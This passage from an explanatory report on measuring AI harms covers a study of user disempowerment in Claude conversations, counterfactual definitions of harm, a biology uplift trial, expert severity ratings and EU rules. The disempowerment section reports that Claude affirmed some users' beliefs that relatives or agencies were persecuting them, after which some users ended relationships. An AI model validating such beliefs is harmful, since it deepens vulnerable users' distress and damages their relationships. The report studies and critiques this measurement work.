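| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% | 270 |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgements | None found | 0 |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

The 720 conversations may include many with only moderate potential, so the ratio of 0.048 to 0.076, almost two thirds, cannot be read as the share of severe cases that led to distorted beliefs.

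These percentages are small, but at the same rates a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Some users who believed such stories ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The rate also rose with each level of user vulnerability. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when the user was more vulnerable, but they were more strongly associated with authority projection and attachment than with vulnerability.

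### How far to trust the ratings

To check Claude's ratings, Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Claude's rating matched the person's exactly in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%.

The second figure is a weak check on a scale with only four levels. If the person had used all four equally often, a rater who answered "mild" every time would have come within one level on 75% of cases. This test also counts a severe rating of a moderate case as agreement, although the main findings depend on the difference between the two. Exact agreement is more informative, but with only one human rater, nobody can tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first any more often than Claude did.

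The problem is worse for rare events. Opus rated about 1% of 110,000 conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in every hundred, the errors alone would produce about 1,100 cases, nearly the whole count. A check on 50 conversations is too small to detect such an error rate. The published range for actually distorted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, doesn't account for rating errors either, because it reflects only sampling error.

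Other errors make the counts too low. In a separate test, the first filter threw out about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Users who regret a message may also never return to tell Claude, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably lower bounds. The figures are lower bounds only if Opus missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. Sharma and colleagues argue that false alarms must be rare because they would otherwise have noticed many while searching for examples, but they didn't measure the rate.

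Claude Opus may also have been too lenient, because it was judging conversations with Claude. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that language models give higher marks to text from models of the same family. It also criticises the usual way of validating AI judges, which is to show that their scores correlate with people's. If the people had vague instructions or understood the concept differently, agreement with them is weak evidence that the AI's scores are valid.

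At least one factor, authority projection, seems to have poor discriminant validity. Under the guide, raters should score it as "none" when users place themselves above the AI. Yet in the 539 conversations the researchers analysed for this factor, the second most common pattern was users telling Claude to call them "Master" or to act as a servant.

The finding on vulnerability has a related weakness. Under the guide, raters give distorted beliefs a higher severity when the stakes are high, which includes mental health crises and threats to life. Such crises also make a user's vulnerability severe, so the same reply from Claude can get a worse rating because the user is vulnerable. This is sensible, since false reassurance can do more damage in a crisis. But it means that the rating rules create part of the association between vulnerability and disempowerment potential, and the study doesn't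 show how large that part is.

The remaining association may not be causal. Vulnerable users probably talk about relationships more than other users do, and the rates are higher in those conversations regardless of vulnerability. They may also write more about themselves, which gives the rater more to notice. An experiment that varied only the user's vulnerability could help separate these explanations.

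Users' ratings are also hard to interpret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Perhaps they didn't notice what was happening to them, or perhaps the definition counts as risky something that many people knowingly want, such as being told what to do. Approval was below average in conversations where users had acted against their values. That fits the definition, but Opus often identified those cases because the user expressed regret, which would make low approval likely anyway.

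Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four authors, including the lead author, worked there. The results are unflattering enough that a wish to protect the product can't have determined everything. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they have no access to the conversations, but the researchers published their rating instructions, which other companies could apply to their own chatbots.

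### Keeping the steps visible

The 8% figure for relationships and lifestyle includes every conversation in which at least one of the three kinds of potential was rated moderate or severe. Requiring all three would lower the figure, but readers can't tell from the 8% alone by how much.

In *Branching Out*, NIST researchers Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) propose a *measurement tree* to make such rules visible. The individual observations are at the bottom of the tree and the overall score is at the top. Each point above the observations summarises the points directly below it by a stated rule. Suppose one pair of observations is 1 and 3, and another is 2 and 2. Taking the average at every point gives both pairs a score of 2, and the whole tree also scores 2. Taking the maximum instead gives the pairs scores of 3 and 2, and the whole tree scores 3.

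Greenberg and colleagues tried this on three AI systems. They scored each system from 0 to 10 on the risk that it would fail to work properly for its purpose, with higher scores meaning more risk. The observations came from questionnaires and experts who labelled conversations. These are the results for a system that plans meals.

| Part of the tree | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Scripted tests | 6.30 |
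| Sessions with people who tried to make it fail | 3.39 |
| Sessions with people who used it and then answered a survey | 2.80 |
| **Overall score (the maximum of the three)** | **6.30** |

If the top of the tree used an average instead of the maximum, the overall score would be 4.16 rather than 6.30. Someone who saw only the 6.30 might conclude that the meal planner often fails its users. The tree shows that this score comes entirely from the scripted tests, which had small samples, and that the sessions with users went much better. The maximum is a reasonable choice for a safety check because a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another. But it also makes the overall score depend on whichever test has the worst result, even if that test is the least reliable.

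The trees also show when a ranking is unjustified. Greenberg and colleagues define one tree as riskier than another only if it scores at least as high at every point. This definition doesn't rank the meal planner against a system that summarises television programmes. The television system had the lower overall score, 4.29, but that score came from the sessions with users, where the meal planner scored 2.80. Greenberg and colleagues advise against ranking these systems in any case, because the trees don't yet include uncertainty.

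A tree makes the steps easier to criticise, but it can't show that they are right. "Unnatural dialogue", one of the items in the pilot, still needs a definition and evidence that it is related to whether a meal planner works. Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation of their index as future work.

### How much validation is enough

People who build AI systems may reasonably complain that this work never finishes. The concepts stay contested, and companies replace their models every few months. Wallach and colleagues also want researchers to revalidate an instrument whenever they use it in a new context. They admit there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, but they ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are high, and for a clear account of the definition, the instrument and the checks.

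They also say that researchers who already think about their assumptions shouldn't find the process a heavy burden. This is true of writing down a definition, but validation can take a lot of work. At the rate that Sharma and colleagues found, people would have to read about 130,000 randomly chosen conversations to collect 100 with severe potential to distort beliefs, or about 10,000 if they read only those that had passed the first filter.

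The amount of validation should depend on the decision. If Anthropic wants to know where to look first for disempowerment, the evidence is probably good enough, because a fair number of wrong ratings wouldn't close the gap between 8% for relationships and less than 1% for software. If a regulator wanted to limit severe cases to 0.05% of conversations, the same evidence would be far too weak, because nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below that limit.

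Some decisions don't require agreement on the definition of harm. One of the medical chatbot's two graders found that 1% of its answers were dangerous, and the other found 4%. If a new version cut these figures to 0.5% and 2%, the makers could prefer it without settling which grader was right. They would have to settle this if the new version gave fewer harmful answers but left out more warnings.

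## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

People who agree on which of the medical chatbot's answers are dangerous can still disagree about how much harm it does. Suppose hospital records show that 100 people a month go to hospital after acting on a dangerous answer, but 40 of them were already so ill that they would have gone anyway. The chatbot then caused only 60 of the 100 hospital stays, and no one can tell from the records which ones they were.

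On the fifth view, the chatbot harmed only those 60 patients, because the other 40 would have been no better off at the baseline.

### From words to a formula

Philosophers call this idea the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm. An action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off overall had nobody taken the action. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. When only the outcome matters to the person affected, it is:

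harm = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

*a* is the action someone took and *y* is what happened. The sum runs over every outcome *y\** that could have followed from a *default action*, such as doing nothing. *U* is how good an outcome is for the person. *P* is the probability that the default would have led to *y\** for this person, given what did happen. If *y\** would have been worse than *y*, the term is zero, so a benefit to one patient can't cancel a harm to another. Reversing the subtraction gives the formula for benefit.

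Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. In both cases 80% survive. This is what happens to 100 patients, if the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered by themselves and those who wouldn't:

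| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Lives, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| **Survivors** | **80** | **80** |

Each treatment produces 30 more survivors than no treatment. Treatment 1 saves 30 people and harms nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that the average difference an action makes equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

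Most doctors would prefer treatment 1, but survival rates give them no reason to. Each patient gets one treatment or none, so researchers can count the survivors in each group but can't find out whether a patient who died would have lived untreated. A bigger trial wouldn't help, because the survival rates would still be 50%, 80% and 80%. Given those rates, either treatment could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20 of every 100 patients. The maximum is 20 because only 20 of every 100 treated patients die. To narrow the range, doctors need to know why patients die.

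Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to trial data. Compared with the dose that had the largest average effect, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which couldn't be tested in the trials.

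### When something else would have done the damage

Treatment 2 kills 20 patients through the allergy, but ten of them would have died of the disease anyway, so the formula does not count those ten deaths as harm.

When one cause produces a bad outcome before another can, philosophers call it *pre-emption*. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack didn't harm him, though most people would say it did.

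Chatbots create the same puzzle. Suppose a user follows dangerous advice from one chatbot but would have got the same advice from a second if the first had refused. The first chatbot's maker could argue that its chatbot made no difference. The second chatbot's maker could have argued the same if its chatbot had given the advice instead.

Beckers and colleagues propose a definition that avoids this. An action harms a person if:

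1. the outcome is worse for the person than a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing that the analyst sets in advance;
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, the analyst changes the action but may hold other facts as they actually were. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the analyst holds that fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, the second chatbot didn't answer. If the analyst holds its silence fixed and removes the first chatbot's answer, the user would have been fine, so that answer harmed the user.

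The default utility also helps distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. If the default is that Robin has no clubs, he hasn't fallen below it. A waiter who gets no tip also misses out on a benefit, but waiters in the United States rely on tips, so the default there could reasonably include one.

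Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts differently. They choose a default action to suit the case, and in cases of pre-emption they leave out effects that pass through what someone else would have done. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets analysts choose freely which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues answer with a counterexample in which a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, but Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the officer harmed him, because the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired.

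Neither definition gets every case right, and which one to use probably depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to allow a chatbot needs to know how many fewer people would get hurt without it, which is the simple counterfactual question. A court deciding who is responsible for one user's injury needs something closer to the causal definition. Under the counterfactual one, two companies with dangerous chatbots would both be excused if either chatbot would have caused the same injury without the other.

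### Choosing the default

Both definitions need a default, and facts about the chatbot don't determine what that default should be. In another invented case, a woman with an infected cut asks the medical chatbot for advice. It tells her to see a doctor if the swelling hasn't gone down in two days. She follows the advice and spends four nights in hospital.

| Default | Nights in hospital under the default | Effect of the chatbot's answer |
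|---|---|---|
| A doctor sees her the same day | 0 | Harmed her by four nights |
| She finds the same advice on a website | 4 | Made no difference |
| She gets no advice and waits a week | 10 | Spared her six nights |

The first row seems the fairest comparison if she could easily have seen a doctor, and the last row if the nearest clinic is a day's drive away. But if the company advertises that its chatbot is as good as a doctor, one could hold the chatbot to a doctor's standard even when its users have no doctor. Choosing the default therefore involves judging what people are entitled to expect, as well as what they would otherwise have done.

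Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind. A hospital uses an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than people do, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human reader would probably have achieved for this patient. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default. They don't try to settle it, and they regard this flexibility as a strength of their definition. The definition does make clear what the two sides disagree about, but nobody can calculate the harm until someone chooses a default.

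The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, is hurt. The manufacturer had given the car only two options in such a case, to hit the fence or do nothing, and doing nothing would have hurt Bob more. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered round the obstacle. If he is right, the manufacturer can no longer defend the crash as the less harmful option. Companies decide what their systems can do, so they shouldn't be the only ones to decide which alternatives count.

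An evaluator can at least report results against several baselines. If the chatbot did worse than a doctor, a website and no advice, the choice among them would not change the finding that it did harm.

### What a randomised trial can measure

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the AI system, which is a common objection to counterfactual definitions of harm. Randomised trials avoid part of this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to the system or the baseline, so the two groups should be alike on average. The difference in their results then estimates the system's average effect.

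Misuse researchers call this difference *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. SaferAI's cyber models also start from a baseline without useful AI, but experts estimate the difference.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 153 participants, who all had little laboratory experience, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the results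 didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

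The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They then combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. For these models and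 users, a modest benefit is most plausible and a very large one is unlikely.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biology experts and forecasters with strong records to predict the trial's results. According to Hong and colleagues, the group predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's interval, but only four people in the AI group succeeded, whereas 27% would have been about 21.

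How much AI helps also depends on the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that on computer-based tasks, beginners with AI did better than both beginners with only the internet and experts. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which may be easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

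A trial's average can't show whom the AI helped, for the same reason that survival rates can't distinguish the two treatments. Even if the trial's rates were exact, AI might have enabled all of the 5.2% who succeeded with it and misled all of the 6.6% who would have succeeded without it. Or it might have changed the outcome for almost no one. This matters a great deal in medicine, where a chatbot with no average effect could be saving some patients and killing others. It hardly matters for biological weapons, because the danger depends mostly on how many people could make one, whoever they are.

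### Newer models

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. Anthropic had already added protections when it released Claude Opus 4, also in the trial, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

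Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was still below this higher threshold, but he doubted that the company's tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

Developers have rarely had large trials to base such judgements on. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a trial with human participants for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. The groups in that trial had 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days writing a plan and did no laboratory work. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that long trials don't fit companies' release schedules, and recommends running them on a separate schedule, ideally every six months. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

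### What a baseline can hide

Some wrongs leave nobody worse off. Suppose the chatbot company's staff read users' medical questions for fun, and no user ever finds out. The users' health, money and mood are the same as they would have been otherwise, so comparing those outcomes shows no harm. Defenders of the counterfactual account can reply that privacy is part of wellbeing, so losing it makes the users worse off. This gives the right answer, but only because someone has decided in advance that the intrusion counts as a loss. Rights-based accounts treat the intrusion as a wrong whether or not it causes a loss.

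A baseline can also move. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of beginners can complete a dangerous task without AI, and that each new model makes the success rate a fifth higher than the previous model did. A company that compares each release with what is already available would find a small effect every time. After ten releases the rate would be 31%, but a rule against releases that double the success rate would not have blocked any of them.

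Using AI can worsen the baseline it is measured against. Suppose doctors miss 10 of every 1,000 serious illnesses and an AI system misses 12, so the system does harm compared with doctors. Some years later, doctors who have come to rely on the system miss 15 when they work without it. The system still misses 12, but by the same comparison it now prevents three missed illnesses.

Keeping a fixed baseline from before the change is the obvious remedy, but this gets harder as AI spreads. Hong and colleagues had to block even the AI summaries in search results to give their internet group a baseline without AI, and four of the group's 76 members still reported using AI tools occasionally. Few people now search the web without such summaries. The trial therefore measured what the models added to an internet without AI, but a company deciding whether to release another model also needs to know what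 it would add to the models people already have.

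## Whether different harms can be put on one scale

Suppose the makers of the invented medical chatbot can afford only one repair this year. One option would prevent 20 hospital stays a month. A second would give the 5,000 users who write in a regional dialect answers as good as everyone else's. A third would stop staff from reading users' private questions for fun. To choose, the makers have to compare damage to health with unequal treatment and loss of privacy.

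Assessors could convert all three harms to a common unit, such as money or healthy years of life. They could rank the harms without saying how much worse one is than another. Or they could refuse to trade some harms off against others, because people have rights to privacy and equal treatment, and benefits elsewhere can't make up for violating those rights.

Harms are hardest to compare when one is tangible, such as an injury or a financial loss, and the other is intangible, such as discrimination. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US research centre, that sorts AI harms into these two groups. One event can cause both kinds. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Dutch system that wrongly identified thousands of families as welfare cheats. An accountant could add up the money those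 families lost, but not the unfair treatment they suffered.

### The case for a common unit

Anyone with a limited budget already trades harms against one another. If the makers spend their money on preventing hospital stays and leave the privacy problem alone, they act as if the hospital stays matter more. Without a stated exchange rate, they may also be inconsistent. For example, they might spend $50,000 to prevent a hospital stay in one country but refuse to spend $5,000 to prevent one in another, and so prevent fewer stays than they could have with the same money.

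US agencies use such a rate for deaths, based largely on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation's value for 2023 was $13.2 million. This is a price for small risks spread over many people and is not meant to be the worth of a particular person's life.

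Health economists often count healthy years instead. A year in full health counts as one, and a year of illness counts as less, depending on how bad the illness is. Suppose a patient loses half a healthy day for each day in hospital and a tenth for each day ill at home. Four days in hospital then take away two healthy days, and a month of illness at home takes away three. By this measure the illness at home is the greater harm, but at the invented prices used earlier ($15,000 for a hospital stay and $500 for the others), the hospital stay was 30 times worse. The rankings differ because the dollar figures mostly reflect the cost of treatment, while the healthy days reflect how the patient feels.

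Neither unit suits the privacy problem well. The makers could ask users what they would pay to keep their questions private, but some would not name a price, and rich users would offer more than poor ones for the same privacy.

A risk score can also set an exchange rate between harms without anyone noticing. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) propose that companies score 64 observable factors, such as how much data a system handles and how hard its errors are to correct, and add up the scores. An auditor can check these factors more easily than a manager's hunch. But in a simple sum, an extra point for data volume counts as much as an extra point for errors that are hard to correct, and no observation could show that the two are equally bad.

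### How 272 experts rated severity

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they were familiar with, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

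For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. (They also rated who is most vulnerable to each risk.)

The scale described every level in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The table shortens the descriptions for four of them.

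| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
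| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Larger breaches, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse | Global loss of privacy |

These five risks had the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophic harm | With pragmatic measures |
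|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

If nothing changes, the experts estimate at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, five risks stay above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and none of the 24 falls below 5%.

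Saeri and colleagues caution that their experts have no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The results also depend on where each level of harm begins. In the pilot version, catastrophic financial loss started at $10 billion. The researchers raised this to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and would already have counted as catastrophes on the old scale. As a result of the change, a loss of $50 billion no longer belongs to any level.

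### The price of a death

A scale that puts a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level implies a price per death. If "casualties" means deaths, these are the implied prices at the start of each of the top three levels.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
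| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

At the Department of Transportation's value, a million deaths would correspond to a loss of $13.2 trillion, which is 132 times the $100 billion that the scale pairs with them. A loss of $100 billion would correspond to about 7,600 deaths, which is only severe on the scale. Other scales imply very different values. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting platforms, and cite a question on one of these, Metaculus, that pairs 1,000 deaths with a loss of $200 billion, or $200 million a death.

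Each level covers a wide range, and the thresholds aren't meant as exact equivalences between harms. An expert can judge that a disaster would be catastrophic without knowing exactly where the level starts. But Saeri and colleagues doubt that the harms described within a level are equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They also suspect that some experts focused on harms that are easy to count, such as financial loss. So when two experts each give catastrophe a 20% chance, one might mean an economic collapse and the other a world dictatorship.

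When the experts were asked which three risks worried them most, the risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use came 8th out of 24, although it came 20th for severity. The scale may leave out something that worries them about this risk. However, the question also let them choose risks outside their expertise, which may explain the difference.

### Why an average of ranks misleads

The five risks in the results table have almost the same average level, but their chances of catastrophic harm range from 12.8% to 21.5%. The average hides this difference because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor.

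It can even rank two risks wrongly. Suppose risk A is certain to cause substantial harm, while risk B has a 60% chance of causing negligible harm and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Numbers for the five levels | Average for A | Average for B | Worse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.6 | A |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 100 | 4,000.6 | B |

If we know only the order, either numbering is valid, so we can't use the averages to tell which risk is worse. The same problem arises when ratings of hazard, exposure and vulnerability are multiplied.

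For financial loss, the experts' scale does specify how far apart its levels are, and this supports the second result. Risk A would cost at most $100 million, while risk B's expected loss would be at least $40 billion. Most levels begin at 100 times the loss of the level below, so the level numbers are roughly logarithms of the loss. Averaging them repeats the mistake in the copyright calculation, where averaging the logarithms of court awards hid the rare, enormous ones.

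If one risk is at least as likely as another to reach or exceed each level of harm, its average harm score is at least as high whatever numbers an analyst assigns to the levels. Risks A and B can't be compared this way because A is more likely to cause at least substantial harm, while B is more likely to cause a catastrophe. An analyst who knows only the order of the levels should therefore leave A and B unranked.

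### AI Harmonics

The best argument for ranks is that people can agree on which harm is worse without agreeing on how much worse it is. Vei and colleagues think annotators would readily put bodily harm above financial loss, and financial loss above a minor inconvenience, but would disagree about the size of the gaps. They designed AI Harmonics to use only the order.

Their data were 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository. The annotators had recorded the type of harm and who suffered it, but not how severe it was. Vei and colleagues therefore ranked the groups of people harmed and used those ranks as severity. From least to most severe, their order was:

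1. artists and content creators
2. subjects
3. businesses
4. investors
5. workers
6. users
7. vulnerable groups
8. government
9. the general public

For each type of harm, they drew a curve that shows how incidents accumulate from the lowest rank to the highest, and took the area under it as the score, called AIH. They prove that AIH is a linear function of an older index based on average rank. With nine groups, it works out as:

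AIH = (average rank − ½) / 9

AIH is itself an average of ranks. As Vei and colleagues intended, it doesn't depend on the numbers the user assigns to the groups, but only because it replaces them with equal steps from 1 to 9.

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, or an average rank of about 8.2. Most of these harms must have fallen on the government or the general public, the two groups the researchers ranked highest. The score depends on who was harmed and not on how badly, so a worker killed by a robot would count as 5 and a member of the public misled by an advertisement as 9.

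Vei and colleagues say that their order of groups is only illustrative and can be replaced. With other orders, the score for political and economic harms could range from 0.13 to 0.86. They tested the results by swapping neighbouring groups at random up to five times, and the types of harm stayed in nearly the same order. This is a mild test, since reversing the order of groups would take 36 such swaps.

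### What 1,498 incidents show

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used better data, from 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Each incident is rated for severity from 0 to 5 in the same ten areas that the Delphi study used, with separate ratings in each area for direct, indirect and inferred harm.

The researchers calculated AIH from these ratings, then added a *concentration score*. The score extends the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to all three kinds of rating at once. The table shows six of the ten areas, with the average rating that each AIH value implies.

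| Area | AIH for direct harm | Implied average rating (0 to 5) | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.370 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 1.37 | 0.378 |
| Financial loss | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical harm | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental damage | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The areas with the lowest average ratings have the highest concentration scores. Ranking all ten areas by concentration score reverses their order by average rating, except that financial loss and differential treatment swap places.

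This happens because the concentration score measures how unevenly the incidents fall across the five positive ratings. Almost every incident has a rating of 1 for environmental damage. If every incident had that rating for all three kinds of harm, the formula would give 0.462, close to the actual score of 0.461. The formula would also give 0.462 if every incident were an environmental catastrophe with a rating of 5, because the score depends on how similar the ratings are and not on how high they are.

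Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't by itself mean that harms are more severe, common or important, but they suggest that high-scoring areas may deserve a closer look when someone sets priorities. With these data, a regulator who followed that suggestion would look first at the areas where the tracker records the least severe harm. The Delphi experts' worries are a better reason to look at environmental harm, because a list of separate incidents is a poor record of gradual effects such as the energy use of data centres.

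### Harms that violate rights

If harms and benefits go into one sum, any wrong becomes acceptable once enough other people gain a little. A large enough city could justify falsely accusing a family of fraud by saving every other household ten cents. People who reject this can hold that the family has a claim against the city, which other households' savings don't satisfy. They don't have to think that a false accusation is infinitely bad.

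The EU AI Act follows this reasoning only in part. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For *high-risk* systems, including many used in education and the courts, it treats risks to fundamental rights like risks to health and safety. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

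Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* first. As Ferrigno and colleagues explain, this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and the users of certain other systems. The assessment has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
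- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The list includes no severity scale and no level of harm at which the organisation must give up its plans.

These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), though the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the Act's core requirements remain. The bans have applied since February 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as those in education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It is therefore too early to know whether the assessments will change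 what organisations do.

### How a balancing test differs from a sum

European courts usually decide whether a limit on a right is lawful by testing its *proportionality*. In an invented example, a city uses an AI system that recovers $5 million a year in benefit fraud but wrongly accuses 50 families. For $1.5 million a year, caseworkers could check each case first, which would prevent 45 of the false accusations.

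An analyst who values a false accusation at $20,000 would reject the checks, because preventing 45 of them is worth only $900,000. A court would ask a series of questions instead:

1. Does the system serve a legitimate aim?
2. Does it help to achieve that aim?
3. Could the city achieve the aim as well with less damage to people's rights?
4. Is the remaining damage proportionate to the benefit?

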